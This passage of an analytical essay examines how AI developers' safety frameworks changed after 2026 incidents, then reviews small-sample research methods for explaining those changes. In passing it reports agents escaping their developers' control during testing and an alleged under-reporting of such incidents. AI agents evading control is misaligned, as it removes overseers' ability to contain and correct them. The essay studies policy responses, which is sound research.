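Lawsuits came too late to cause the first changes. OpenAI and Anthropic had paused work and introduced new safeguards by the end of August. A public interest law group sued OpenAI on 29 September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*), and California sued on 16 November. But outside pressure could still have contributed. Press coverage began in July, European regulators were already in talks with both companies by 31 August, and a company can act because it expects to be sued.

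The most serious incident also attracted the most attention, so outside pressure and firm-specific learning predict nearly the same ranking of responses. OpenAI said in August that its measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, but it had an obvious reason to present them that way. The close match between what failed and what OpenAI changed is more persuasive evidence of firm-specific learning, because a company trying mainly to satisfy the press could have announced almost any impressive safety measure.

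Outside pressure explains what the companies told the public better than it explains their first technical changes. Google confirmed its incidents about seven weeks after Irregular says it informed the developers, and only after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. OpenAI's incident was made public by the victim before the company disclosed it. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit. These were not necessarily successful attacks. If the complaint is accurate, public reports omit incidents that OpenAI could have learned from.

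Politics and imitation seem to have mattered more by November, when OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said that the assessments supported its commitments under the White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* treats this as an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* argues that nobody was forcing it to act, and notes that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz adds that the November agreements don't provide the employee-level access that Altman promised. That shortfall makes the accord a slightly better explanation for the agreements, because OpenAI mentioned the accord and not the stronger pledge.

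OpenAI signed the agreements on the day California sued. Such agreements take more than a day to negotiate, so the lawsuit can't have caused them, although OpenAI already knew the state was investigating.

### Practice changed faster than text

OpenAI stopped some of its research immediately after the Hugging Face incident, but had still not published a new Preparedness Framework four months later. On 18 August, it promised to "evolve" the framework and involve outside organisations. On 28 September, it published guidelines for the safety documentation it thinks companies should complete before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The November account described research environments cut off from the live internet and safety cases during training,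 but it was not a new version of the framework.

Staff changes may have contributed to the delay, but the facts are disputed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

Anthropic's policy shows a similar gap. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists recent policy changes on automated research, new biological and chemical weapons, and how the company writes and reviews its risk reports, but none on keeping models contained during tests.

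A manager can order a pause in an afternoon, while a new framework needs drafting, legal advice and approval. More importantly, a company can always be stricter than its framework requires without revising it, but to be less strict it has to rewrite the framework, use an exception or break its own rules. A list of revisions will therefore omit many tightenings but include a larger share of loosenings, which makes companies look more inclined to loosen than they are.

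Companies can tighten their safety policies as simultaneously as they loosen them, if changes in practice count as well as changes in published text. OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their practices within about six weeks, between mid-July and the end of August 2026. The competitor clauses spread over six months, and the pause pledges were weakened over at least fourteen months. The comparison is uneven because it sets the practices of two companies against the published texts of four. But it still shows that companies can move together for reasons other than competition, because competition discouraged the changes that OpenAI and Anthropic made that summer.

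Changes in practice are also easier to reverse. In *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), eWeek asks whether OpenAI's next framework will make its emergency safeguards permanent. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has since complained that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other developers were applying comparable standards. OpenAI wants common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind their competitors.

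Suppose OpenAI's new framework requires monitoring for half the work the company monitored in the autumn of 2026. A coder comparing it with the 2025 text would correctly record a tightening, even though OpenAI would have promised less than it was already doing. If the framework appears in January 2027, it will also coincide with New York's new AI law, and an observer who has only the list of versions may wrongly credit the law with a change that began in July.

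## What four companies can and cannot show

Better records would prevent some of these mistakes, but the comparison would still include only four companies. That is too few for most statistical tests, and several of the usual remedies for small samples help less than they seem to.

### How easily four companies loosen together

Suppose each company decides independently and has a 50% chance of loosening something in its safety framework in a given year. The chance that all four do so in the same year is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has an 80% chance, the chance that all four do so rises to about 41%, so four independent companies would loosen together in about two years out of five.

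An 80% chance is plausible for a company that revises its framework every year. If a revision changes ten clauses and each has a 15% chance of becoming looser, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%.

Coincidences become even more likely when the observer chooses the period after seeing the changes. If all four companies have a 6% chance of loosening in the same year, and the observer would have found this striking in any of three years, the chance of seeing it at least once is 18%. A longer window also raises the chance. The pause pledges weakened over as long as eighteen months. A company with a 0.5 chance of loosening in a year has about a 0.65 chance over eighteen months, which raises the chance for all four from 6% to 17%.

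Coincidence is much less likely when all four companies loosen the same clause. If each company independently had a 15% chance per year of loosening a given clause, all four would loosen the same named clause within eighteen months only about 0.2% of the time. If any of ten clauses would have counted, the figure is about 2%. Four unrelated decisions are therefore a poor explanation for the weaker pause pledges, unless such pledges are unusually likely to weaken. If each pledge had a 60% chance of weakening over the period, all four would weaken 13% of the time.

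### Exact tests with very few companies

In a permutation test, a researcher assumes that an event had no effect and works out how often chance alone would produce a result at least as striking as the real one. That probability is the p-value, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

Suppose one of four companies was exposed to an event and then changed its policy the most. Even if the event had no effect, that company would have had the largest change one time in four, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/4. If two of the four were exposed, there are six possible pairs, so the smallest p-value is 1/6. This kind of comparison cannot reach 0.05 with four companies, however large the difference. The same limit applies to the earlier comparison between Meta and the three companies that signed the EU Code.

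If four of thirteen companies are affected, there are 715 possible groups of four, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/715, or about 0.14%. But this test assumes that the event was equally likely to affect any four of the thirteen. If the four were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, a small p-value might only reflect how these developers differ from smaller ones such as Naver and Cohere.

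### Companies that influence one another

The calculations so far treat each company's decision as separate. If decisions are correlated, a group of companies provides less information than its size suggests. A standard formula gives the number of independent companies that would be equally informative:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of companies and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if their decisions are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. At a correlation of 0.5, four companies provide about as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

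| Companies | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 13 | 13 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

In the last column, even a hundred companies would provide only as much information as two independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI developers, but it is probably well above zero. The companies read one another's frameworks, and in 2026 the same contractor was involved in incidents at all four. Staff also take ideas with them when they change employers, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

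The formula applies to averages, such as how often companies loosen their rules. Correlation matters less when an observer compares two companies, because an influence that affects both equally cancels out. Imitation is harder to deal with because it removes the difference the observer is looking for, and the reflection problem described earlier makes imitation hard to detect.

### More causes than cases

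In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare (2017), four students fall ill after eating different lunches, but all four had coleslaw, so the coleslaw is probably the cause. The philosopher John Stuart Mill called this the method of agreement. People reason the same way when they see that all four AI companies weakened their pledges and faced competition, and infer that competition was probably the cause.

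The sociologist Stanley Lieberson objects to using Mill's methods on so few cases. Lieberson (1991), in *Small N's and big conclusions*, identifies four assumptions that this reasoning requires, and considers them unrealistic for most social processes. The lunch example shows how each could fail:

- *The cause always produces its effect.* Bad coleslaw might make only some people ill, so a healthy student who ate it would not prove it safe.
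- *Nobody has made a measurement error.* One student might have forgotten eating the coleslaw.
- *There is only one cause.* Two of the students might have had flu.
- *Causes do not interact.* The coleslaw might be harmful only to students with a particular allergy.

All of these problems can arise with safety frameworks. In December 2025, METR still listed Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting development, but the Future of Life Institute found no wording on pauses in the framework Google DeepMind had published that September. With only four companies, a disagreement about one of them can decide whether all four retreated or only three. Causes can also interact, because a rival's weak safeguards matter more to a company whose framework has a competitor clause.

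Four companies are also too few to separate six possible causes: competition, federal politics, law, a publication deadline, a company's own findings and a rival's revision. If each is either present or absent, there are 64 combinations, and four companies can show at most four of them at any one time.

In a 1994 textbook on research design, the political scientists Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba gave a formula for the number of observations a study needs:

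n = σ² / ((1 − R²) × S² × V)

- σ² is the variation in the outcome that the known causes leave unexplained.
- R² is the share of variation in the suspected cause that the other causes can predict.
- S² is how much the suspected cause varies between observations.
- V is the uncertainty the researcher will accept, measured as the variance of the estimated effect.

If competition affected every company equally at all times, S² would be zero and no number of observations would be enough. If their exposure did vary, but the other causes predicted 75% of that variation, the study would need four times as many observations as it would if they predicted none of it. King, Keohane and Verba estimated that even under favourable conditions, a researcher would probably need more than five observations but fewer than twenty.

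Many qualitative researchers reject this standard. Mahoney and Terrie (2007), in *Comparative-Historical Analysis in Contemporary Political Science*, argue that it suits researchers who want to estimate the average effect of a cause across a large population. Researchers who want to explain particular events have a different aim, and may already be studying every relevant case. Mahoney and Terrie also cite a calculation that five cases can be enough for 95% confidence that a factor is necessary for an outcome.

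A simple version of that calculation starts with even odds that the factor is necessary rather than present half the time by chance. Each case of the outcome in which the factor is present doubles those odds. The odds are 16 to 1 (94%) after four cases and 32 to 1 (97%) after five, so four AI companies seem to fall just short.

However, this argument works badly for competition, which never stopped and so would pass the test even if it had no effect. The companies are also not independent of each other. If they count as only 1.6 independent cases, the odds are roughly 3 to 1, or a 75% probability.

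Mahoney and Terrie are more persuasive when the goal is to explain individual decisions. Explaining why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026 requires evidence about that decision, which a larger sample of companies might not provide.

### Who gets into the record

Outsiders can see a company loosen its rules only if the company has published them. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen developers that had published rules, including Shanghai AI Lab, which is not on METR's list of twelve.

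Even fewer companies have any particular clause. On METR's list, only Magic, G42, Microsoft, Nvidia and the four companies compared here have conditions for halting development. A company that never promised to halt can't weaken that promise, so it may look steadier than Anthropic even though it promised less. Companies can also run out of promises to weaken, so a period without further weakening doesn't necessarily mean they have become more careful.

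The group of publishers is also changing, because Californian law now requires frameworks from large developers that would not have published them voluntarily. If the newcomers write modest frameworks and rarely revise them, the average rate of loosening will fall even if no existing publisher changes its behaviour.

Unpublished changes can bias the record further. Suppose a company loosens its practices four times and tightens them six times. If it publishes three of the loosenings but only two of the tightenings, 60% of the published changes will be loosenings, although the true share is 40%. Adding more companies would not correct this bias if they all publish in the same selective way.

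### Adding clauses or companies

King, Keohane and Verba recommend looking for more observations within the cases a researcher already has. Henry Brady, another political scientist, notes that their book ends with a chapter on increasing the number of observations, and he questions whether the best advice for people who study a few cases is to stop doing so. He accepts, though, that qualitative researchers may benefit from more observations.

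Clauses in a company's safety framework are not independent observations, because the same people often draft them at the same time. Counting fifteen clauses at each of four companies would give a dataset of 60 rows. But if clauses within a company have a correlation of 0.5, each set of fifteen provides about as much information as 1.9 independent clauses. The 60 rows then provide about as much as 7.5, even if the four companies have no influence on one another. King, Keohane and Verba also warn against counting related observations as independent.

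Counting clauses doesn't improve the permutation test either. A law that covers one of the four companies covers all of that company's clauses, so there are still only four ways to choose the affected company, and the smallest possible p-value is still 1/4. Clauses are more useful for comparing different kinds of rule within the same company.

Adding the other nine publishers would bring in some companies that probably have less to do with the four leaders than the leaders have with one another. It would also add variety, since some of the nine are based outside the United States and others make most of their money from products other than AI models. This would help most in testing explanations based on national politics or law.

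The additional frameworks differ so much that they are difficult to compare. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve on its list, and describes Cohere's and Nvidia's frameworks as emphasising risks in specific domains rather than only catastrophes. Mahoney and Terrie warn that adding even a few cases can bring in causes that did not matter in the original ones. For example, Naver may keep a clause unchanged because its models are far from the relevant threshold, which would reveal little about how OpenAI responds to competition. The larger group is worth coding, but researchers should compare companies only on clauses they share. Only eight companies share conditions on halting development, and if four of them are affected, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70.

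### Synthetic control

Economists sometimes use a method called synthetic control, which compares a case affected by an event with a weighted average of several unaffected cases. They choose weights that make the average match the affected case before the event, then check whether the two diverge afterwards. The method works best with many possible comparison cases and a long record of measurements before the event.

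Safety frameworks provide neither. Meta had published only one major version before its 2026 rewrite, so it has almost no earlier trend to match. With so little data, different weights can fit the past equally well and lead to opposite conclusions.

Synthetic control is the least promising of these remedies. With only three rivals, different mixes of them can match a company before an event and give opposite results afterwards. Suppose the company scores 4 for the strictness of a clause before the event, while rivals A, B and C score 2, 5 and 6. An equal mix of A and C gives 4, as does a mix of one-third A and two-thirds B. After the event, the company scores 3, B falls to 2, and A and C stay the same. The company seems to have loosened by 1 relative to the first mix, which is still at 4, but tightened by 1 relative to the second, which has fallen to 2. The method also needs comparison companies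 that the event did not affect, and a common shock would leave few of those.

### Checking rules that should not have changed

It is better to look at policies that a suspected cause should not have affected. If competition led companies to weaken their release rules, it should have had little effect on duties that take little effort and don't delay a product, such as a yearly review of the framework. If both kinds of rule loosened equally, a general rewrite or a new legal team might explain the changes better.

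*Implication Analysis*, inspired by research on smoking and lung cancer, recommends a broader version of this approach in which researchers find as many consequences of a theory as possible and look for evidence on each. For AI companies, a theory about competition predicts which clauses change, which companies change them first and whether they restore the old rules when pressure eases.

This comparison uses each company as its own control, which removes the effect of anything that influences all its policies equally. But four companies make a small test. If each company were equally likely to loosen its costly rules more or its cheap rules more, and the companies acted independently, all four would loosen the costly ones more 1/16 of the time, or about 6%. If the companies' choices were correlated, that result would be weaker evidence.

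The hardest part is finding rules that the cause should not affect. OpenAI's yearly safety drills required few resources, for example, but a company trying to speed up its releases might still drop them while simplifying its framework. Researchers should therefore decide which rules belong in each group before they look at the changes.

### Process tracing

Another option is to study individual decisions closely. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines process tracing as the systematic examination of evidence that can help to test an explanation, often by following a sequence of events. He describes four kinds of test:

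- A *straw-in-the-wind test* makes an explanation slightly more or less plausible.
- An explanation must pass a *hoop test* to survive, but passing doesn't confirm it.
- Passing a *smoking-gun test* strongly supports an explanation, but failing doesn't rule it out.
- A *doubly decisive test* confirms one explanation and eliminates its rivals.

Collier illustrates these tests with a Sherlock Holmes story in which someone drugs a stable boy's curry. Only a member of the horse trainer's household could have done it, so a suspect from outside fails a hoop test. A guard dog's silence that night suggests it knew the intruder, but this is only straw-in-the-wind evidence.

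The strength of each test depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the explanation were right than if it were wrong. The table uses invented probabilities and assumes a 50% chance, before the test, that the explanation is right.

| Test | Chance of evidence if right | Chance of evidence if wrong | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
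| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 99% | 5% |

Public dates provide some hoop tests. The dates given earlier rule out version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as the model for Google DeepMind's loosening. They also rule out the Trump administration as the cause of Anthropic's broader competitor exception. Each conclusion rests on a single company and needs no statistical test.

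Smoking-gun evidence is harder to find. If someone at Anthropic had written in an internal memo before the rewrite that the company should drop its pause pledge because a particular rival would not stop, that would be strong evidence of competitive pressure. Companies rarely publish such memos, so the lack of one is only weak evidence against it. California's lawsuit could make internal OpenAI records public, but the case concerns the Hugging Face attack and would probably reveal more about monitoring than about competitor clauses.

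Process tracing has its own problems, including missing causes and errors in the evidence. People can also disagree about which test a piece of evidence provides. The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic is at most a straw in the wind for version 3.0 because it concerned a different policy, though its date alone might make it look like a smoking gun.

Evidence can support one explanation without weakening another. *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011), a set of classroom exercises accompanying Collier's article, uses Sherry Zaks's distinction between rival explanations that exclude each other and those that can operate independently. Pressure and learning can operate independently, so a memo about competition would show that pressure mattered without ruling out that Anthropic had also learned something.

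Methodologists disagree about whether this kind of evidence can be combined with statistical data. Beck (2017), in *Causal Process "Observation"*, disputes a proposal by Brady, Collier and Seawright to add it to quantitative datasets. The dispute matters little in practice here, because four AI companies barely make a dataset. A memo can still help someone choose between explanations, even though it doesn't add a fifth company to the comparison.

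Researchers have often used statistical studies and case studies in turn. Comparative Politics Newsletter (1998) describes how statistical studies first found that democracies rarely fight one another, and case studies then added to that work. With so few AI developers, researchers have to rely more on close study of individual decisions from the start.

### Predictions before the next revision

Researchers can also write down what each explanation predicts before a company publishes its next framework. This stops them from choosing the period or clause afterwards, but it does not make the companies more independent. Each prediction needs a deadline, a rule for coding the result and a statement of what would count against it. The table gives examples that researchers could have registered at the end of November 2026.

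| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | By the end of 2027, at least two of the four companies weaken a rule that delays releases, while cheap duties stay the same | Both kinds of rule loosen equally |
| Law | By July 2027, companies covered by New York's new law add terms that appear in it but in no earlier framework or law | Companies outside the law add the same terms at the same time |
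| Firm-specific learning | OpenAI's next Preparedness Framework requires monitoring when models use tools in training, and Google DeepMind's next framework does not | OpenAI leaves out the rule, or both companies add it |
| Shared learning | By the end of 2027, two publishers with no disclosed incident add rules for containing models during tests and cite the 2026 incidents | Only companies with incidents add such rules |
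| Imitation | If Anthropic writes its 14-day wait into its policy, a rival adopts a wait of the same length within six months without citing evidence for that length | No rival adopts one, or a rival had decided on it first |

A registered prediction is most useful if the other explanations make it unlikely. A prediction that some company will loosen its safety policy in some way next year would be almost useless, because that outcome is likely under nearly every explanation.

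The four companies revise their frameworks often enough that researchers could test predictions about them fairly quickly. But most of the revisions are Anthropic's, and a long run of successful predictions about Anthropic might be weak evidence about Meta. Companies could also read the predictions and change the wording of their frameworks to avoid an embarrassing result. Researchers could reduce that risk by keeping the predictions sealed in an archive until the new framework appears.
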